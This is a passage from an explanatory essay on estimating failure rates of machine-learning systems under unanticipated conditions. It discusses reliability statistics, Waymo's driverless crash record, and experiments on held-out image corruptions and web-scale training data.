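This estimate only works if the developers don't repair faults while they count. If they fix each fault as soon as it appears, no kind can occur twice. System A would then produce ten problems in 10,000 hours, each of a different kind, and the estimate would be 10/10, as bad as for B. To avoid this, the developers can save repairs for the end of the test, or run the unrepaired version in parallel on the same inputs and count its failures. The timing of the failures also helps distinguish the systems. System A's ten faults would on average all have appeared within about 3,000 hours, while system B's would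 keep appearing at the same rate.

The forecast of the rate after repairs also assumes that each repair removes a whole kind of fault and adds no new one. If half of A's repairs don't work, it still fails once per 200 hours, regardless of the estimate. The number of kinds seen only once also depends on how engineers decide which failures are of the same kind. That number is zero if they file every failure under "perception error", and it equals the total number of failures if they give each one its own description.

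An estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing is left, either. If system A had an eleventh kind of fault that occurred once per 100,000 hours, nine tests out of ten would miss it. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are missing. A remaining rate of 0.0099 an hour could come from 9,900 kinds of fault that each occur once per million hours, or from 990,000 kinds that are each a hundred times rarer. A related open research question in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is how to estimate the number of object classes missing from the training data. Another question it lists is whether engineers could put a limit on how far conditions will shift. Good–Turing can't provide that limit because it assumes that the next 10,000 hours will be like the last.

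### Very low failure rates

The amount of testing needed depends on the failure rate people will accept. As Varshney and Alemzadeh note, the public accepts far more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft. For civil aircraft, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support a claim that an aircraft meets this target, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

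Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian method, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after $T$ hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another $t$ hours is $T/(T+t)$. When $t=T$, this is one half, so the assessor can give the system only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. That is far short of establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

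Redundancy saves very little testing, because nobody can verify that two programs fail independently, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If two programs each fail on one flight in 100,000, testers could check the individual rates with a few hundred thousand flights each. If the failures are independent, both programs fail on only one flight in ten billion. But if just one in a thousand of the first program's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail on one flight in 100 million, a hundred times more often. To rule that out by testing, the developers would need 300 million flights without a joint failure.

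The numbers for road vehicles are less extreme but still large. Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

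### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations ignore everything the developers know about the system except its test record. An assessor who has studied the design may have good grounds for believing that the failure rate is low. A Bayesian calculation can include that belief, but it needs a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which few assessors could defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposes that assessors state only the part they can defend. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits their statement.

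For example, an assessor might have confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and want to know how confident to be, after $n$ clean trials, that it is at most some larger value $b$. The least favourable distribution puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where the system is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing the tests. For small rates, the confidence after testing is then at least

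$$\frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}+(1-\theta)e^{-nb}}$$

If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, then about 8,300 clean trials justify 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The rule of three requires 30,000 trials, so the assessor's prior knowledge replaces more than two thirds of the testing. With an initial confidence of 50%, however, the conservative method needs about 32,700 trials, so the prior knowledge does not reduce the testing required.

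The gain is larger if the assessor can claim that the system may have no faults. If the assessor is 90% confident that it has none, the chance that it will run for as long again without failure is at least 97%, compared with one half in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. That confidence could be reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked line by line, but not for an image classifier that makes mistakes on its ordinary test set.

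Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Their method is probably the best available answer to the RAND calculation, because it shows how much of the claim comes from driving and how much from prior belief. But the prior belief is the weak part when the data issues are unanticipated. If the assessor's 90% confidence comes from an analysis of known hazards, that analysis could have left out the clustered radiators, and the confidence would then be too high for the failures at issue here. The trials also have to represent the conditions of use.

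### The record of a driverless fleet

Since 2016, Waymo's driverless taxis have driven nearly as far as Kalra and Paddock's lower figure. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

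The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Companies report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported.

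| Record | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

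The intervals in the Waymo rows are calculated from about 183 injury crashes and 3 serious ones, the counts implied by Waymo's published differences. The calculation assumes that the human crash rates are exact, which is not quite true. For example, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

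Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly answers this by comparing Waymo with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Empty taxis also lower Waymo's injury count, because nobody inside can be hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample were empty. But Waymo reports a similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, a measure that doesn't depend on passengers.

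So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed much less than the average human driver on these streets. This evidence also covers unanticipated data issues. The miles come from actual use rather than a designed test, so the record includes any strange object or lighting the cars encountered, at its natural frequency. Such issues contributed to at most about three serious crashes in 271 million miles. A heavy tail of rare faults means that repairs may not lower the rate much further, but the measured average is still valid, just as the test measures system B's failure rate correctly.

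Waymo says that it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. The IIHS sample contains no fatal Waymo crash, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The human rate in the same areas was about 2.2, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had about a one in three chance of the same clean record.

An average can also hide a bad result in an unfamiliar place. In Austin, where Waymo had driven about half a million miles by the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes. The crash rate was slightly above the human rate, but the 95% interval ran from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The earlier miles in Phoenix couldn't have established that result, and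 Teoh and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to future locations.

None of the five areas in the comparison has appreciable snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where California suspended Waymo's driverless service in November 2026 after cars had entered restricted areas, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The 82% therefore can't be assumed to hold in snow or on freeways.

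Software changes cause a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a release has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate. Any stronger claim about that release must rely on its predecessors' record and assume that the changes did no harm. The whole fleet may also run the same software, so a new condition that causes errors in one car could cause them in hundreds on the same day. This would violate the intervals' assumption that crashes occur independently.

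An outsider also can't tell from these figures whether the fleet is more like system A or system B. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo vehicle to be a likely or possible main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, so most of the count reflects what other road users did. According to Infobae, Koopman has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can play down edge cases and minor incidents. A Good–Turing estimate would need a count of the system's own failures by cause, including failures that didn't lead to a crash. Waymo's public comparison sorts crashes into 11 types, such as intersection and single-vehicle crashes, which describe the collision but not what the software got wrong.

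## Laboratory experiments: training on one kind of distortion and testing on another

Researchers can't test a system on a data problem that nobody has thought of, but they can imitate such a test by training a model on some image distortions and testing it on another. To interpret the score, they also need two comparison models of the same design. A model trained only on clean images shows whether training on the other distortions helped at all. A specialist, trained on the held-out distortion itself, shows how well a model could have done.

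Suppose the held-out corruption is rain on the lens. A model trained on clean images gets 30% of the rainy pictures right, a model trained on blur, noise and fog gets 35%, and a model trained on rain gets 80%. Training on the other corruptions therefore gave 5 of the 50 percentage points that training on rain can give. If the model trained on rain had also scored 35%, the rain might have hidden too much of each picture.

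### People and networks on distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the clearest experiments of this kind. The researchers grouped some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and bottle, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

The researchers first compared people with three standard networks trained on ordinary photographs. Between three and six people took part in each of twelve experiments, for a total of 82,880 trials. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. The networks did about as well as people when the pictures lost their colour or had the wrong colours. They did slightly worse than people at low contrast and much worse with blur, rotation and uniform noise, which adds to each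 pixel a random amount from a fixed range. One network classified nearly every picture with strong uniform noise as a bottle.

The researchers then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion at the same strengths as in the test. Wherever they had human results to compare, each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, so the network's design did not prevent it from learning to handle these distortions. But training on one distortion helped only slightly with a few of the others and made performance on some worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

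Two further networks were each trained on all but one of the distortions in the experiment. One network's training left out uniform noise, and the other's left out salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight conditions they were trained on, but only about 11 to 14% on the one left out. Specialists in these two kinds of noise scored above 70%. Guessing would score 6.25%, so these networks' improvement over chance was at most about an eighth of the specialists'. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, since each network could handle eight conditions at once.

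This is strong evidence that leaving a distortion out of training can cause the failure, because the networks had the same design and their training differed mainly in which distortions it included. It's weaker evidence about how large the failure usually is, because every network without specific training did worst on the two held-out distortions, and nobody ran the same test with another distortion, such as rotation, held out.

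The human results are evidence that people recognise objects through unfamiliar distortions. The participants had presumably never seen many of these exact distortions, yet they coped with most of them better than the ordinary networks did. Geirhos and colleagues have no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, though. They think people would handle it about as well as uniform noise, but they base this on an informal comparison.

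### ImageNet-C

Results are hard to compare when each team chooses its own corruptions, and a team can pick the ones on which its method does well. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a shared test called ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The types include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation.

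For each type of corruption $c$, the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network:

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate at severity $s$. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50 averaged 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). On a second measure, which counts only the errors the corruptions add, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. By this measure, several years of progress in accuracy on clean images had added almost nothing to robustness. Some newer designs did better without any training on corruptions, and a much larger network scored 80% on the second measure.

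Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the 15 corruptions and ask them to disclose it if they do. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four spare corruptions for tuning a method. If researchers follow these rules, all 15 types are held out. But the rules exclude corruptions by name, so a team can obey them while training on a distortion that has nearly the same effect on the network as one of the 15.

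### Similarity between training and test distortions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves and tested them on motion blur. No training image had motion blur, but a picture overlaid with shifted copies looks blurred. These networks did much better on the test than a network trained on clean images, while networks trained on pictures with altered colours did not.

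To measure such similarities, they describe each change to an image by its effect on a network trained in the ordinary way:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for image $x$ in its last hidden layer, and $t$ is the change. So $f(t)$ is the average shift in the features when the change is applied. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is

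$$d_{MSD}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the augmentations that the scheme produces. In other words, it is the distance from the typical effect of the corruption to the closest augmentation in the sample.

It is important to measure distance to the closest augmentation rather than the average one. Suppose noise has a value of 0 on some feature and blur has a value of 10. If a training scheme adds noise to half the images and blurs the other half, the average value is 5, which is far from both. But the network still trains on many noisy images, and the minimal sample distance to noise is 0. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training on mixtures of noise and motion blur. The error on noisy images stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero.

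The main experiment used every possible subset of nine simple image edits, five geometric and four of colour, for a total of $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes. A network was trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) with each scheme and tested on the CIFAR-10 version of the 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. (A rank correlation of 1 means that distance and error put the schemes in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.) Distance predicted error poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between photographs.

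So robustness spreads beyond the exact distortions in the training data, but mostly to similar ones. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding a few augmentations similar to the test distortion lowered the error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. A team that doesn't know which distortions its system will encounter can therefore train on a wide range of augmentations with little added error, in the hope that one of them is close to what the system encounters. This is probably the best argument from these experiments that developers can prepare for problems they haven't anticipated.

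It is harder to predict which distortions a network will treat as similar. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike to people, but training on one gave Geirhos and colleagues' networks almost no protection against the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite work from 2016 in which training a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to cope with others. The minimal sample distance measures similarity using a network's features instead of human judgement, and the two can disagree. In Mintun and colleagues' comparison of augmentation methods, "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, behaved more like noise than blur.

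Developers also can't calculate the distance to a corruption they haven't thought of, just as they can't calculate Dai and colleagues' bound for an unknown perturbation set.

### Deliberately dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation works mainly through similarity, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do less well on corruptions unlike those it contains. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that a network trained with only standard augmentation had similar error rates on the old and new sets (58.1% and 57.7%). They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

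| Training method | What it does to training images | Reduction in error on ImageNet-C (points) | Reduction on the new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Applies edits that a search program chose for ordinary accuracy | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Changes the texture with style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise to square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Overlays copies with random edits | 8.9 | 5.3 |
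| DeepAugment with AugMix | Also distorts images inside another network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The reductions are differences from the network with standard augmentation. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were equally good on ImageNet-C, so those scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer AugMix. On the new set, however, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth.

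The averages also depend heavily on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without two of them, Patch Gaussian's average error would have been 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard augmentation. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on one kind of noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called "inverse sparkles" they cut it only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

Tests on other models don't support the objection that the new corruptions are simply harder for any robust model. Of the five models Mintun and colleagues tested that didn't rely mainly on augmentation, two did about equally well on both sets and three did better on the new one. A more serious objection is that the distance measure can be wrong. It put one of the new kinds of noise far from ImageNet-C, although the researchers consider that noise conceptually similar to one of the original 15 corruptions. Every augmentation method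 in the comparison improved performance on that noise, so the new set may understate how much is lost on corruptions that are truly dissimilar.

### Attacks of a kind not used in training

Researchers have run the same experiment with an adversary, who looks for a change that makes the model fail. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). To score a model on an attack, they add up its accuracy at six strengths of that attack, divide by the best total achieved by training against it, and multiply by 100. A model that scores 50 on an unfamiliar attack is therefore half as accurate as the best models trained against that attack.

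The table shows results for models trained against increasingly strong versions of one common attack, which changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The last column gives the average result across six other kinds of attack, including warping and simulated fog and snow.

| Training strength (weakest = 1) | Accuracy on clean images | Score against the attack used in training | Average score against six other attacks |
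|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack at strengths up to 4 gave considerable protection against the others. Above 8, the model lost protection against the other attacks while its score against the training attack was still rising. A team that tested only the training attack would choose a strength of 16 and lose some protection against the others.

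Training against another attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, raised the average score against the six others to 50.7. This helped against attacks as different as warping and snow, but Kang and colleagues found no such improvement for fog. Training against both pixel attacks together took twice as much computing and raised the average to only 50.9. AugMix, which doesn't use attacks, raised the average for an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on clean images.

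Training a model against one kind of attack protects it much better against that kind than against others. In Maini and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained against one kind of pixel attack classified 50.7% of images correctly under that attack, but only 16.0% under another. Their network trained against three kinds scored 48.0% and 53.0% on the same two tests.

Maini and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits against two kinds of change and tested it on a third. It scored only about 2 points lower on the third kind than a network trained against all three. This is weak evidence against Geirhos and colleagues' result, because the held-out kind was an easy case. One kind used in training limited the largest change to any pixel, and the other limited the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The held-out kind limited the square root of the sum of squares, which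 always lies between those two quantities. Maini and colleagues present the result as exploratory and see no reason in principle why such defences should work beyond the changes they cover.

Training against more kinds of attack didn't always make a network more tolerant of ordinary corruptions, either. On the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, the normally trained network scored 66.0%, the network trained against all three kinds of attack scored 74.2%, and a network trained against just one kind scored highest, at 82.7%.

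### When training makes other distortions worse

There is a mathematical reason to expect that tolerance of random noise and tolerance of attacks will improve together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear model, whose boundary between two answers is flat. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value makes the model wrong a fraction $\mu$ of the time, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

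$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction $\mu$ of the curve below it. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy version is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$ away from the original. An occasional error under random noise therefore implies that an attacker can find an error more than 20 times closer. Ford and colleagues found that real networks follow this relationship fairly closely, and that training against attacks also reduces errors under noise.

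The benefit does not extend to every distortion, as their CIFAR-10 results show:

| Test | Ordinary training | Training against attacks | Training on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the corruption benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (typical of low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast change, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

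Both methods raised the benchmark average but made performance much worse under heavy fog and reduced contrast. A plausible reason is that fog and low contrast leave only faint differences between an object and its background. A network that has learned to ignore small differences that noise or an attacker might have added may also ignore the ones that show the object. A team that chose either method for its higher average would have made its system much worse in fog.

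A narrow training set can encourage a network to learn a shortcut. If an attacker can change each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit only slightly, a network can resist the attack by rounding every pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues examined seems to have learned to do this. But rounding can't restore a pixel that noise has blacked out completely. On images with that kind of noise, the network was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for an ordinarily trained one.

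Ford and colleagues' most surprising result was that light JPEG compression removed most of the benefit of training on noise. The creators of ImageNet-C reported saving its corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. The team applied the same corruptions without saving the pictures, which avoided the compression, and compared the results. Training on noise raised a network's accuracy on noisy photographs from 40.3% to 67.5% without compression, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% with it. At the most severe level of noise, the noise-trained network was right on 57% of the uncompressed pictures and 10% of the compressed ones, although people can barely see the difference.

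On JPEG-compressed pictures without added noise, the noise-trained network scored 63.6% and the ordinary one 56.2%, so compression alone was not the problem. The noise-trained network also did better on noise alone, but lost most of its advantage when pictures had both distortions. A camera that works in poor light and compresses its images before sending them would produce this combination.

### Natural changes and newer models

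Nearly all of these corruptions are computer simulations, and researchers disagree about what they reveal about real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) concluded that synthetic augmentation can help with real-world changes. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right about the data they used, because training on synthetic changes may help only with natural changes that resemble them. They didn't test this explanation on real-world corruptions.

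If this is correct, simulated fog is useful to the extent that it resembles real fog to the network, and developers can check that only by collecting pictures of real fog. They would have neither the simulation nor the pictures for a problem they had not anticipated.

The experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and most of the networks were trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures. Later models trained on very large and varied collections of images cope with many of the ImageNet-C corruptions without special training, and researchers have built harder tests for them, such as LAION-C. The older experiments showed early signs of this. One of the five models that Mintun and colleagues tested on their new corruptions had learned from a vast collection of loosely labelled images, and its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions. Accuracies of 11 to 14% on unfamiliar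 noise should therefore not be taken as typical of current systems.

The causal result depends less on the models' age. Geirhos and colleagues controlled what went into the training data, so they could show that models failed on a distortion because it had been left out. When a model is trained on a billion pictures from the internet, researchers often don't know which distortions the data contain. If the model performs well on snowy images, they can't easily tell whether it has learned something general or was trained on many snowy photographs.

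### The limits of held-out designs

A held-out corruption is new to the model, but the experimenter had to think of it and write a program to produce it. Experiments can therefore sample only distortions that people imagine and know how to simulate. ImageNet-C would not have included the clustered radiators or the early electric scooters, which aren't corruptions in any case. Those inputs weren't degraded, but they came from something in the world that the training data didn't contain.

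Failures in these tests are therefore more informative than successes. One bad score on a held-out corruption refutes the claim that a model tolerates distortions in general, while a good score shows only that the model tolerates that corruption at the strengths tested. Suppose a model passed all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C without having trained on any of them. By the same calculation as for clean test records, the 95% upper bound on the share of corruption types it fails would still be about 18%. Even that bound holds only if the 15 types are a random draw from the corruptions that occur in use, but the researchers chose them because they are common and easy to generate.

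The benchmark also gives each type of distortion equal weight, so its average doesn't estimate how often a system will fail in use. Two delivery robots running the same model would get the same ImageNet-C score, but their error rates would be very different if one worked in a foggy port and the other in a dry warehouse.

Reusing a benchmark makes its held-out corruptions an even weaker imitation of unanticipated ones. Once the benchmark is public, researchers keep the methods that do well on it, so the held-out corruptions influence the design of new models even if nobody trains on them. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruption types into two groups, one for developing a method and a dissimilar one for the final test. They note that the four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

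## Laboratory experiments: models trained on very large and varied data

ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million pictures, while many newer image models have trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web. Their better scores on ImageNet-C could mean that they have learned to recognise objects through almost any distortion. Or the web might contain so many blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures that the models saw most of the test distortions in training. In the first case, developers could expect a model to cope with a problem that nobody has met before, but in the second it would cope only if the problem resembled something on the web.

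Researchers have two ways to tell these apart. They can remove one kind of picture from the training data, retrain the model and see how much worse it does. Or they can test the model on invented distortions so strange that the web is unlikely to contain them.

### Removing drawings from the training data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from web pictures and their captions. It converts both into lists of numbers, and training brings the numbers for a picture close to those for its caption. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers outside OpenAI can train copies on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned pictures.

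CLIP does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's categories. ImageNet's training set contains very few drawings, but the web has many. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the drawings with no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

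To measure how much CLIP's score on the drawings depended on close matches in its training data, researchers started with about 200 million pictures and removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test drawing than anything in ImageNet was. A copy of CLIP trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full collection. The researchers would expect a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

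That seems to favour the first explanation, but the removal left many drawings in place. It took out very similar drawings of dogs if the test included a drawing of a dog, but it could leave drawings of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) estimated that drawings, paintings and similar images still made up at least 6.4% of a data set pruned in this way, or about 11 million pictures. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings and paintings, and used it to collect 57 million photographs with hardly any drawings among them.

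A CLIP model trained on these photographs was right on 39.7% of test photographs but only 17.8% of test drawings and paintings. A model trained on 57 million random web pictures was right on 37.0% of the photographs and 39.6% of the drawings and paintings. When 13 million of the first model's training photographs were replaced with drawings and paintings, the scores were 39.0% and 40.8%. Adding more photographs didn't close the gap. On most of the sets of drawings and paintings, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random web pictures, whether they were trained on 4 million pictures or 57 million.

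The two results are compatible if CLIP can combine things it has learned separately, which the 2023 study suggested but didn't test. For example, after training on photographs of dogs and drawings of cats, it would often be able to recognise a drawing of a dog. Broad data would then prepare it for far more than the particular pictures in the data. But most of the advantage disappears when the data lack a whole style.

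The 2024 study is the better evidence about unanticipated problems because it removed nearly all pictures of one kind. But it tested only one kind of difference, and only on a fairly small version of CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger data sets and for other differences, but nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of pictures.

### Distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

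In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found web pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how a web-trained model handles unfamiliar distortions. As a replacement, they designed six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories, producing more than 130,000 pictures.

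The study tested 58 image models and 19 people, who together completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. The participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had practised only on distortions other than those tested.

To check that the pictures were still recognisable, Li and colleagues took one large model trained on about two billion web pictures and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 336,000 photographs with the six distortions. The first two columns of figures show its accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The last two show the best published score of any model without this fine-tuning and the best score of any participant.

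| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Before | After | Best other model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short coloured lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitch | Shifts parts sideways and separates the colours | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
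| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches from other photographs | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's accuracy on undistorted pictures (99.8% before, 99.2% after). The large gains on mosaics, lines and stickers mean that the distorted pictures contained enough information, but the model hadn't learned to use it before fine-tuning. So training on two billion pictures had not closed the gap in accuracy between distortions that were in the training data and those that weren't.

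They did narrow it, though. Before fine-tuning, the model's improvement over guessing was already between 30% (stickers) and 90% (checkerboard) of what it was afterwards. For Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 networks, the corresponding share was at most about an eighth on the noise left out of their training. The comparison is rough because the distortions differ. The figures for stickers and shapes are also less certain than the rest, since the paper's breakdown by strength gives quite different starting accuracies for those two.

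The best model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, while the average participant scored 47.0%. Even a participant with the best human score on every distortion would have averaged only 55.2%. On the first three distortions, the best model and the best person were about equal, given that a score could easily be off by 6 points because each participant saw only about 300 pictures per distortion. On the other three, the best models were far ahead.

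This reverses the result from 2018, when people coped with most distortions much better than networks did. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the kind of network used in those older experiments, averaged 19.9% on LAION-C. The newer models also have different designs and more parameters, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the best of them handled photographs made of vertical lines as well as people did, though nobody built them to do this. This is probably the strongest laboratory evidence against the view that AI systems tolerate only the problems their designers anticipated.

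Some of the success may have come from training that resembled the test. Several of the best models learned by filling in missing patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest this may have prepared them for the sticker and shape distortions. If so, their developers covered those distortions without intending to, much as overlaying shifted copies of a picture prepared Mintun and colleagues' networks for motion blur.

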